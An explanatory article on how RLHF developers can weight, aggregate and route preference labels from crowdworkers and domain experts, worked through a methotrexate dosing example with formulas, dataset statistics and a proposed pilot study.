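# Combining preference labels from crowdworkers and domain experts

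## How preference labels shape a model, and where expertise enters

Developers train language models partly on preference labels. To give one, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some annotators are crowdworkers, who do paid labelling without professional training in the subject of the prompt. Others are domain experts, who have that training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using these labels to change a model's behaviour.

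Suppose a patient asks how often to take methotrexate tablets prescribed for rheumatoid arthritis. One response is warm and neatly laid out. It explains what the drug does, suggests taking the tablet with breakfast, and wrongly gives the schedule as one dose a day. The other correctly says, in two flat sentences, to take it once a week, on the same day each week, and to ask a pharmacist if unsure. Mistaken daily use can cause life-threatening or fatal toxicity, according to *Spotlight on oral weekly methotrexate* (2025), a bulletin from Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator. If three crowdworkers pick the daily response and a pharmacist picks the weekly one, the developer must decide how to train on four labels that favour the dangerous answer three to one.

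### From labels to behaviour

The pipeline starts with a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT.

The developer first samples several responses to each prompt, preferably from the model being trained or a closely related one, since models differ in how they write. Annotators then compare the responses. Ouyang's contractors ranked between four and nine at a time, and each ranking yielded a comparison for every pair, so one person ranking nine responses produced 36 comparisons. A contractor who wrongly believed methotrexate is taken daily could have repeated that mistake in every pair that compared an answer recommending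 daily doses with one recommending weekly doses. Lambert also points out in *Preference Data* that a label only shows the annotator preferred an answer to the alternatives shown, and that the chosen answer may itself be wrong.

When several people have judged the same pair, someone has to decide how to combine their labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this as a separate step in the pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues mostly didn't need this step because, to save money, they had a single contractor label most comparisons, so most disagreements went undetected.

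Next comes the reward model. This is a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, a score for the response. Training adjusts the scores until preferred responses tend to come out above rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

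Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If the daily answer scores 1.5 and the weekly answer 0.4, the difference is 1.1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1.1), or about 0.75. Adding ten to both scores would not change this result, because the formula depends only on the difference between them.

For each comparison the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the label the annotator chose:

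$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)$ is shorthand for $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Applied to the four methotrexate labels, this loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, three in four. The scores above are therefore roughly what the labels ask for. A real reward model cannot fit one comparison in isolation, though, since the same network scores every response. Three votes for the daily answer may also nudge up other answers with a warm tone and a tidy layout.

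In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as when comparing two poems. But annotators may also compare responses that contain a dosing schedule, which does have a right answer. They then judge correctness together with tone, length and clarity, and the reward model reduces all of these to one number.

Reinforcement learning then changes the language model itself. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model is only trustworthy on responses resembling those it has seen. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

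$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number $\tau$ is the KL coefficient. A small value lets the model drift further in search of reward.

The exact solution to this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives the two methotrexate answers equally often. With a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal model prefers the daily answer by three to one, which matches the annotators' split. With 0.5 the odds become nine to one, and with 0.1 they are nearly 60,000 to one. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the finished model can still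 behave as if the vote had been unanimous, even when the reward model accurately represents a divided vote.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution and rearranged it, so that the reward of a response becomes $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities (they write the KL coefficient as β):

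$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}\right)$$

Each label now raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. At the first step every pair gets the same weight, because the model and its reference copy are identical. After that, pairs get more weight when the model's current ordering contradicts the label. This is sensible when the label is right. But if a labeller wrongly chooses a daily dose of methotrexate over a weekly one, the push towards the daily dose is strongest where training has moved the model towards the weekly schedule.

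### One annotator standing in for many

Neither loss depends on who gave the label. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) calls this the single-teacher assumption, meaning that all feedback is treated as coming from one canonical person with a fixed level of noise. "Teacher" is the usual word for an annotator in reward learning.

That makes two assumptions about the pharmacist and the crowdworkers. The first is that their labels deserve the same weight. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explicitly weighted labels equally in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper behind Anthropic's early assistants. Their interface recorded how strongly a crowdworker preferred one response, but they dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and equal.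 The second assumption is that the labels are equally noisy, so that someone who knows pharmacology and someone who is guessing have the same chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer. Only methods that give each annotator their own parameter relax this assumption. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, warn that ignoring such differences can bias the estimated reward.

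Early RLHF papers contained evidence against the assumption. Freedman and colleagues cite three of them, published between 2020 and 2022, and put the disagreement between annotators and researchers at 23 to 37 per cent. These figures describe hired generalists judging the output of now-obsolete models, so they should not be used to represent current practice.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their labelers closely and found that they matched the researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons. Bai and colleagues picked crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, did not screen them on their labels, and later measured agreement with researchers of about 63 per cent. The figure of about 73 per cent reported by Ouyang and colleagues is for agreement among labelers, not with researchers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*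 (2019), researchers and labelers agreed on only 38 per cent of sentiment comparisons and 46 per cent of summaries, but they had to pick one response out of four, where guessing alone gets 25 per cent.

None of these numbers is an error rate for crowdworkers. Stiennon's researchers agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time, about as often as the labelers agreed with them. The researchers were also experts in machine learning, not in most of the subjects the prompts covered.

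The single-annotator simplification is defensible when the annotators resemble each other. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent on the unseen group, only slightly below the 72.4 per cent on labelers whose work was in the training data. But every group came from the same screened pool of contractors, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if a domain expert, such as a pharmacist, joined them.

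### Slips, shared mistakes and different standards

The three-to-one vote on methotrexate could have come about in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which.

The crowdworkers might have made random errors, such as misreading "weekly" or clicking the wrong button when tired. Collecting more votes reduces this kind of error. If each annotator independently has a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 per cent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out when errors can be treated this way: annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many ordinary comparisons, with one clearly better response, meet those conditions.

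Stiennon and colleagues' results seem to fit this. Taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If the labelers' errors had been independent and the researchers perfect judges, agreement would have reached 81 per cent. But the researchers were inconsistent too, and a rough allowance for that lowers the expected figure to about 78. Reward models do some of this averaging even when each comparison has only one label. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Bai's largest preference model, trained only to predict crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

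Suppose instead that the crowdworkers read carefully but did not know the dose was wrong. Most tablets are taken daily, the answer sounded confident, and nothing on the screen suggested a problem. This is shared error, a mistake that many annotators make on the same comparison. Adding more crowdworkers then makes the majority less likely to be right, while giving more confidence in the wrong dose. If each has a 30 per cent chance of choosing correctly, a majority vote of three is right 22 per cent of the time and a majority vote of eleven only 8 per cent.

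In an early paper, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. The resulting preference model scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance, although the explanation put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538; 270 is the number needed to win). This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers wrote the misleading answer by hand and the model had trained only on machine-written ones. Still, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long technical text, lists the pattern among the common sources of preference-data error and includes expert labels and fact-checking among its suggested remedies. Rafailov and colleagues motivate preference training with the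 example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should learn about without asserting it half the time. Preference labels will help with that only if enough of the annotators do not hold the misconception themselves.

A third possibility is that the crowdworkers and the pharmacist interpreted the instruction to pick the more helpful response differently, and neither made a mistake. The crowdworkers picked the response a worried patient would find kinder and easier to follow, while the pharmacist picked the one that would not cause a poisoning. Ghafouri and colleagues note that different annotators may read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Repeating the question does not expose the problem, because a person can apply an unusual reading consistently. Bai and colleagues deliberately left the definition to crowdworkers, hoping for diversity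 and the wisdom of the crowd. In the 2019 work, labelers were happy with summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions and stayed in constant contact with them.

The correct label in such a case depends on the target preference, meaning the judgment the developer wants the labels to capture. If the target is medical accuracy, the pharmacist's label is the useful one. If the target is whether a lay reader can understand the reply, the crowdworkers may well be the better judges, and the developer would be wrong to treat their votes as errors.

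Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) defines it as the ability to judge a given item reliably, which can vary by item as well as by person. The pharmacist who catches the methotrexate error may be guessing when the next prompt is about a Python bug, while a crowdworker who has taken the drug for ten years knows that it is taken weekly. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, but this doesn't help when labelers are unaware of the gap, as when someone is sure that the tablets are taken daily.

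A developer can manage labels from crowdworkers and experts through weighting, aggregation or routing. Weighting gives some labels more influence on the loss than others. If all four methotrexate labels are kept, the pharmacist's would need more than three times the weight of a crowdworker's for the weekly answer to score higher. Aggregation turns several labels on one comparison into a single label or a probability. In this example, a majority vote would discard the pharmacist's disagreement, while a probability of 75 per cent would still reflect it. Routing determines who labels each comparison, so the pharmacist gets the question about methotrexate but not the one about Python.

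## Deciding what the labels should measure

Whether the pharmacist's label should have enough weight to outvote three crowdworkers depends on the target preference, which is the preference the developer wants the labels to measure. An annotator's reliability is the probability that their label matches that target, so the same person can be reliable for one target and unreliable for another. Suppose the pharmacist picks the medically correct response 95 per cent of the time, but picks the response that lay readers find easier to follow only 55 per cent of the time, while a crowdworker picks the easier response 70 per cent of the time. Giving the pharmacist's labels extra weight would improve a dataset about correctness but degrade one about readability.

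Methods for handling disagreement often leave this choice implicit. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that every comparison has one hidden true preference, and they estimate each annotator's reliability against it. They describe this preference as a statistical summary of the labels, not an objectively correct answer. Assuming a single preference is reasonable if the disagreements are mostly mistakes. But if two responses differ mainly in length, an annotator who prefers short answers will look unreliable in a pool that prefers long ones.

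### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne separates three roles that annotators can play and argues that each requires different people, instructions and methods of combining votes.

The first is extension, in which annotators answer as the developer would. The developer has a view of what responses should look like but no time to judge thousands of them. It can test candidates against its own labels, drop those who diverge, overrule any single judgment, and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and used 75 per cent agreement with those preferences as a soft cut-off for applicants.

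Annotators can fill this role when they judge tone. If the developer wants a medical assistant to sound calm and plain, a crowdworker who has studied some examples can probably apply the house style as well as a pharmacist, and for less money. The role doesn't suit judgments about dose, because the developer may not know how often people take methotrexate, and an annotator who copied the developer's belief would add nothing. Coyne allows for a developer who simply prefers whatever is medically right. That developer should hire people who can tell what that is, which in practice means treating them as sources of evidence.

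The second role is to provide evidence. Annotators tell the developer something it did not already know, and the developer has reason to change the model even when the labels are surprising. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers, and the two need very different pools of annotators.

On factual questions, annotators need relevant knowledge. For medication dosage, one of Coyne's examples, the developer may exclude people without that expertise. Coyne thinks a majority vote is defensible on factual questions because of Condorcet-style reasoning, which holds that if many independent judges are each right more often than not, their majority is very probably right. Crowdworkers who mostly miss the wrong dose don't meet that condition, so their labels on it should get little or no weight, however many there are. Keeping the vote as a probability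 doesn't help, because a figure of 75 per cent for the daily schedule would describe what the annotators believe, and the correct schedule doesn't depend on their beliefs.

For preferences, the annotator pool should resemble the people whose preferences the developer wants to know. If the question is which tone patients like, the pharmacist counts as one member of the public at most. The developer should record the split, such as three to one for the warmer reply, and not just the winner. Dropping annotators who disagree with the rest makes some sense for doses, but for preferences it removes the variation that the developer is trying to measure. Coyne allows for people who are unusually good at detecting what others think. A nurse who explains prescriptions all day might deserve extra weight on tone, because the nurse knows patients.

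In the third role, authority, the annotators' labels bind the developer because of who the annotators are. Like a legislature's vote, the labels need not be correct about anything. Coyne argues that a group has this standing only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to defer to it. Giving experts extra weight would undermine the reason for deferring. Authority doesn't fit the dose question, because a vote can't make daily methotrexate safe. Annotators could have authority over tone, but Coyne assigns style to developers, who have a legitimate interest in how their product talks to people. Authority suits questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy.

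An ordinary pool of crowdworkers is not a representative sample of the public, so a developer who presents their labels as the public's decision overstates what the labels represent. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it may make the annotators, rather than the developer, seem responsible for harmful outputs.

Problems also arise when annotators could read the same instructions as giving them different roles. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that someone reading this cannot tell whether to apply company policy, their own knowledge or community standards, and suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. More specific wording would help. A developer who wants extension can ask "Which reply fits our style guide?" One who wants evidence about a fact can ask "Given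 what you know, which reply has the right dose?", and one who wants evidence about preferences can ask "Which reply would most patients prefer?" The rules for selecting annotators need to match the role. A developer who hires a pharmacist for their knowledge may lose them by dropping anyone who often disagrees with the majority.

### What annotators disagree about

If most disagreements are about facts, a developer could trust the experts more and ignore these distinctions. Checking whether most are about facts requires several labels per comparison, which few public datasets have.

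MultiPref is the main dataset that also separates experts from crowdworkers. It has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, with four labels per comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two labels come from crowdworkers and two from experts, meaning people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. A graduate degree is only a rough proxy for the ability to judge responses to a particular prompt. Annotators marked which response they preferred overall, whether the preference was clear or slight, and which response was better on each of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They could also mark a tie. *RE-PO* (2025) and Huang and colleagues both report 227 annotators.

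In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset of about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators per HelpSteer2 pair scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers worked out preferences from the differences in score. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses, leaving out pairs where every label was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref 39 per cent of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24 per cent did. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

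They also reported quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large gaps more than small ones. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The value was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both low for labels that developers usually treat as a single signal.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100.

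| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt, with each response taking a valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity, or how much knowledge the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
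| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity comes up in disagreements nearly three times as often as errors do in MultiPref, and nearly twice as often in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. They add that reward models trained in the usual way score pairs of responses about as decisively when annotators are divided as when they are unanimous.

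Their conclusion is probably right for general chat, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the responses instead of asking the annotators. Two responses may differ in length, but the annotators may have disagreed because one of them misread a response, and the list has no category for such mistakes. The samples are also small. With 100 pairs, an observed share of 14 per cent is compatible with a true share of about 9 to 22 per cent.

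The errors row also leaves out errors that all the annotators miss, which should worry a developer most. If all four overlook a wrong dose and prefer the same response, the pair does not count as diverging and never enters the sample. The prompts came mostly from ordinary chatbot conversations, so a developer collecting labels on medication questions should expect factual errors to matter more often than they did here.

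These figures are still a reason not to give experts more weight in every disagreement. Doing so in MultiPref would apply their knowledge to disagreements about errors, but it would also impose their tastes in length and layout on a larger number of disagreements where a graduate degree gives their preferences no extra authority.

### Asking several questions instead of one

Coyne's main recommendation is to split annotation into separate dimensions and choose the role that fits each. For the methotrexate pair, the overall question "which response is better?" could become four separate questions.

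| Criterion | Question | Whose answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Which reply gives the right schedule? | Pharmacists, or others who know the drug |
| Safety | Which reply could do more harm if a patient followed it? | Pharmacists and doctors |
| Clarity | How often does this reply tell you to take the tablet? | Lay readers who resemble the users |
| Tone | Which reply fits the style guide, or which do you like better? | Crowdworkers trained on the guide, or a sample of users |

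The developer has to choose between the two versions of the tone question. The first asks labelers to apply the developer's own taste, while the second collects evidence about what users like.

Safety covers two kinds of question as well. How dangerous a daily dose would be is a factual question, so the pharmacist's answer should count. Whether the assistant should give dosing schedules at all, or send every patient to a pharmacist, is partly a policy question. Knowing the drug helps in estimating the risks of either choice, but the developer should decide how much risk is acceptable for a useful answer, or a representative group should if the developer has agreed to be bound by one. Such questions are common in some data. In a fifth of the diverging MultiPref pairs, both responses were refusals and differed only in how they refused.

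Some evidence suggests that narrower questions produce more consistent labels. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed with each other 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, compared with 61.65 per cent for crowdworkers who gave one overall preference. Researchers who spot-checked a tenth of the labels approved at least 90 per cent of the separate ones but fewer than 80 per cent of the overall ones.

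*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) took this further by collecting both kinds of label on the same questions and answers. Models trained on the separate labels were more helpful and more harmless. However, the training algorithm also changed, so the separate labels may account for only part of the improvement.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) attached a written criterion to every comparison. Its annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. However, the annotators were a small group of PhD students, and the team discarded many samples. It dropped 23 per cent because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15 per cent because the annotators could not agree on a winner.

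These projects support asking separate questions, but none of them had experts judge correctness and lay readers judge clarity. The case for sending the questions to different people therefore rests mainly on the argument about roles.

### Experts' tastes and lay readers' understanding

One objection is that experts have tastes too, so a pharmacist's label on correctness may partly reflect their taste in style. MultiPref provides some evidence for this. The dataset's creators assumed that annotators within a group do not vary, but Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement will come from differences in knowledge, but experts applying the same professional standard should not disagree so often.

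In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, which a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers favoured the better answers, but those also tended to be longer. When the researchers regenerated the weaker answers so that these tended to be the longer ones, much of the preference disappeared. They estimate that length was associated with about 66 per cent of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for better answers. Hiring experts therefore does not automatically remove a preference for long answers, although some of that preference may be justified, because careful legal work often needs more words to cover the exceptions.

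Asking the pharmacist a narrower question reduces the influence of taste, but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues cite research on halo effects, where a rater's overall impression affects their scores on individual criteria. A developer could ask the pharmacist to write down the correct schedule before seeing either reply, and then check the replies against it. The warm tone of the daily answer would then be unlikely to influence the judgment. This works for doses, where the answer is short and settled, but much less well for something like the quality of a legal argument.

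Whether a lay reader can understand a reply is also a matter of fact, but lay readers are better placed than the pharmacist to judge it, because the pharmacist already knows what the reply means and can easily miss what it leaves unexplained. The clarity question in the table therefore tests what readers understood by asking how often they should take the tablet according to the reply, rather than whether they found it clear. Someone who reads "once a week, on the same day each week" and answers "weekly" has understood the reply. Someone who reads the incorrect daily reply and answers "daily" has also understood it, so a high clarity score must never substitute for a check of correctness.

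Crowdworkers are not ideal for this either, because people who read model outputs for a living may cope with dense text better than a worried patient does. The developer should choose readers who resemble the eventual users.

### The cost of splitting, and how to recombine

Separate questions take time to answer. In the same legal study, the lawyers sometimes chose the better of two answers and sometimes scored one answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. An overall comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric score took 4.73, so scoring both answers in a pair would take nearly five times as long as comparing them. The rubric scores were also less accurate, matching the intended order of quality 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 66.9 per cent for the comparisons.

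This is a serious argument against long rubrics, particularly when experts' time is expensive. It applies less directly to the four questions above. The lawyers' rubrics scored answers one at a time on many small criteria, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria came out as ties. A developer can instead have annotators compare answers directly on fewer criteria. Annotators also don't all need to answer every question. The pharmacist can skip tone, and the crowdworkers can skip the dose. If both replies give a weekly schedule, no one needs to judge which schedule is right. For a pair of poems, one overall question is probably enough.

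The developer then needs a rule for combining the answers into one training signal. Coyne replies that a single overall label already involves such a rule. Each annotator weighs the criteria privately, and the developer never finds out how.

Adding up the answers with equal weights is the simplest option. *SpeechCritic* (2026) tested this on comparisons of speech, where annotators judged five dimensions and gave an overall preference. An equally weighted score predicted the majority's overall preference as well as a more flexible model, which was 92.1 per cent accurate. But the aim there was to reproduce the annotators' own overall preference, and with methotrexate, the crowdworkers' overall preference is the problem. If correctness and safety each give a point to the weekly reply, and clarity and tone each give a point to the daily one, the safe answer and the dangerous one tie.

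*Safe RLHF* used a limit instead of a sum. It trained one model to score helpfulness, $R$, and another to score harm, $C$, and then looked for the language model that would

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. During training, the penalty on harm rises when the average harm score is over the limit and falls when it is under. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties. Very high and very low ones improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable penalty. These were tests on a small model from 2023, mostly judged by GPT-4, so they are better evidence for the approach than for any particular setting.

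The formula's use of averages is a weakness for doses, because a model can stay under the limit while giving an occasional lethal reply among thousands of harmless ones. A stricter rule requires each reply to be correct. If the pharmacist finds that only one reply has the right schedule, that reply wins, and clarity and tone decide only between replies that are both correct. But a pharmacist's mistake then decides the comparison on its own, so the developer needs good reason to trust the pharmacist's judgment.

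This rule also discards the crowdworkers' correct judgment that the warm reply, which gave a daily schedule, was better written. To recover that judgment, the developer can have someone correct the schedule in the warm reply and then ask crowdworkers to compare it with the terse one. Both replies are then safe to prefer, and the developer can use the votes to train the model to explain a weekly dose.

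## Testing whether experts and crowdworkers judge differently

Giving pharmacists the correctness question and crowdworkers the tone question is worthwhile only if the two groups would answer those questions differently. Sometimes they wouldn't, and the developer pays professional rates for labels that crowdworkers could have supplied. A pilot in which both groups label the same comparisons can show whether they differ before the developer spends most of the budget.

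### Running the pilot

Suppose a developer takes medication questions from the prompts it plans to train on and assembles 200 pairs of answers to them. Three pharmacists and three crowdworkers label every pair, following the same instructions and without seeing one another's labels. Each group needs at least two labels per pair so that the developer can measure agreement within the group. The interface shuffles the order of the pairs, varies which answer appears on the left, and hides each answer's source.

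Hiding the source of an answer can change how people rate it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that physicians rated AI-written medical answers significantly higher when they did not know their source. Lay participants trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor.

Experts and crowdworkers have to judge the same pairs because agreement depends heavily on how hard the pairs are. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) notes that the researchers on Stiennon's summarization project agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80 per cent on the easiest. A developer who sent the hard pairs to pharmacists and the easy ones to crowdworkers could wrongly conclude that pharmacists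 are less consistent.

It also helps to plant some pairs with a known answer, for instance by taking a correct reply and changing "weekly" to "daily". A sentence of explanation from each annotator shows who noticed the error. Asking annotators how confident they are is probably less useful. When Shekar's participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, they were right about half the time. For the doctors' answers, their average confidence was 3.94 out of 5 whether they guessed right or wrong.

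The analyst uses the labels to find how often annotators agree within each group, how often a pharmacist agrees with a crowdworker, and what kind of answer each group favours when the groups disagree.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who choose at random between two answers will agree half the time, so raw agreement makes annotators look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

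Here $p_o$ is the share of comparisons on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each picks each option. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

Take 100 pairs in which one answer is longer than the other, labelled by one pharmacist and one crowdworker:

| | Crowdworker picks longer | Crowdworker picks shorter |
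|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist picks longer | 45 | 5 |
| Pharmacist picks shorter | 35 | 15 |

The pharmacist and the crowdworker agree on 45 + 15 = 60 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.60. The pharmacist picks the longer answer 50 per cent of the time and the crowdworker 80 per cent. By chance, they would both pick the longer one in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of pairs and both pick the shorter one in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.2, which is low.

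The crowdworker and the pharmacist disagree on 40 pairs, and in 35 of them the crowdworker picked the longer answer and the pharmacist the shorter one. If the disagreements were random slips, the split should be close to 20 and 20, and one as lopsided as 35 to 5 would occur about once in 700,000 tries. Kappa does not show the direction of the disagreement, because two annotators who each picked the longer answer half the time, and whose 40 disagreements split evenly, would also have a kappa of 0.2.

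### Why a consistent crowd can still be wrong

Kappa within the crowd measures only how much crowdworkers agree with each other. Suppose that on 140 of the 200 medication pairs, 90 per cent of crowdworkers pick the better answer. On the other 60, the more fluent answer contains a plausible wrong dose, and only 10 per cent pick the better one. The chance that two crowdworkers agree is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent on the first kind of pair and 0.1² + 0.9² = 82 per cent on the second. If the answers are randomly assigned to sides, chance agreement is 50 per cent, so kappa is 0.64 for both kinds. An analyst who looked only at agreement within the crowd would see no sign that most crowdworkers had picked the worse answer on the 60 pairs.

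The example also includes pharmacists, who each have a 95 per cent chance of judging any given pair correctly. Two pharmacists agree on about 90 per cent of pairs. A pharmacist and a crowdworker agree on 86 per cent of ordinary pairs but only 14 per cent of those with a hidden error, or 64 per cent overall.

That 64 per cent is hard to interpret by itself, because two groups with identical preferences would also agree only 64 per cent of the time if both were inconsistent enough. The analyst should compare it with agreement inside the groups. If a share $p$ of experts and a share $q$ of crowdworkers would pick the first answer in a pair, then

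$$\frac{[p^2+(1-p)^2]+[q^2+(1-q)^2]}{2} - [pq+(1-p)(1-q)] = (p-q)^2$$

The first term is the average agreement within the groups, and the second is the agreement between them. The difference is zero when the groups have the same preferences, however noisy their labels are. In the example it is 86 minus 64, or about 22 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the 60 pairs with a hidden error. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the analyst can shuffle the tags "pharmacist" and "crowdworker" among the annotators many times and count how often the random groups differ at least as much.

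### Errors that crowdworkers miss

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions. The answers differed in length, and some contained deliberate errors of grammar or fact. Following the same instructions, 377 crowdworkers and 20 people the paper calls experts compared the answers. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but not training in the subjects of the questions, and they judged a sample of only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

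Wu and Aji used the choices to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. The crowdworkers' ratings were 1025 for long answers with several major errors and 970 for short correct ones, which implies that they would choose the wrong answer about 58 per cent of the time. The experts' ratings were 892 for the long answers and 1029 for the short ones, which implies that they would choose the correct answer about 69 per cent of the time. Agreement between the two groups, measured by kappa, was 0.08.

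In a follow-up experiment, crowdworkers rated accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. This did not make them check the facts, as they still rated short answers with major errors (955) almost the same as short correct ones (963).

Shekar and colleagues had four physicians grade AI answers to 150 patients' medical questions, and 44 per cent of the answers fell into the low-accuracy group. Across three experiments, 300 lay participants then saw a selection of these answers alongside answers from doctors. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow the advice. This looks like the shared error in the methotrexate example. However, experts also found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors' answers, as the lay participants did, so it is not always a mistake to rate an AI answer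 as highly as a doctor's. The lay participants also gave their highest ratings to the accurate AI answers, which suggests that they could recognise quality to some extent.

Newer models make fewer errors for raters to catch. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote them. The physicians reported a made-up fact in only one of their 450 ratings. They still rated the models clearly differently, with ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and urgency, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally.

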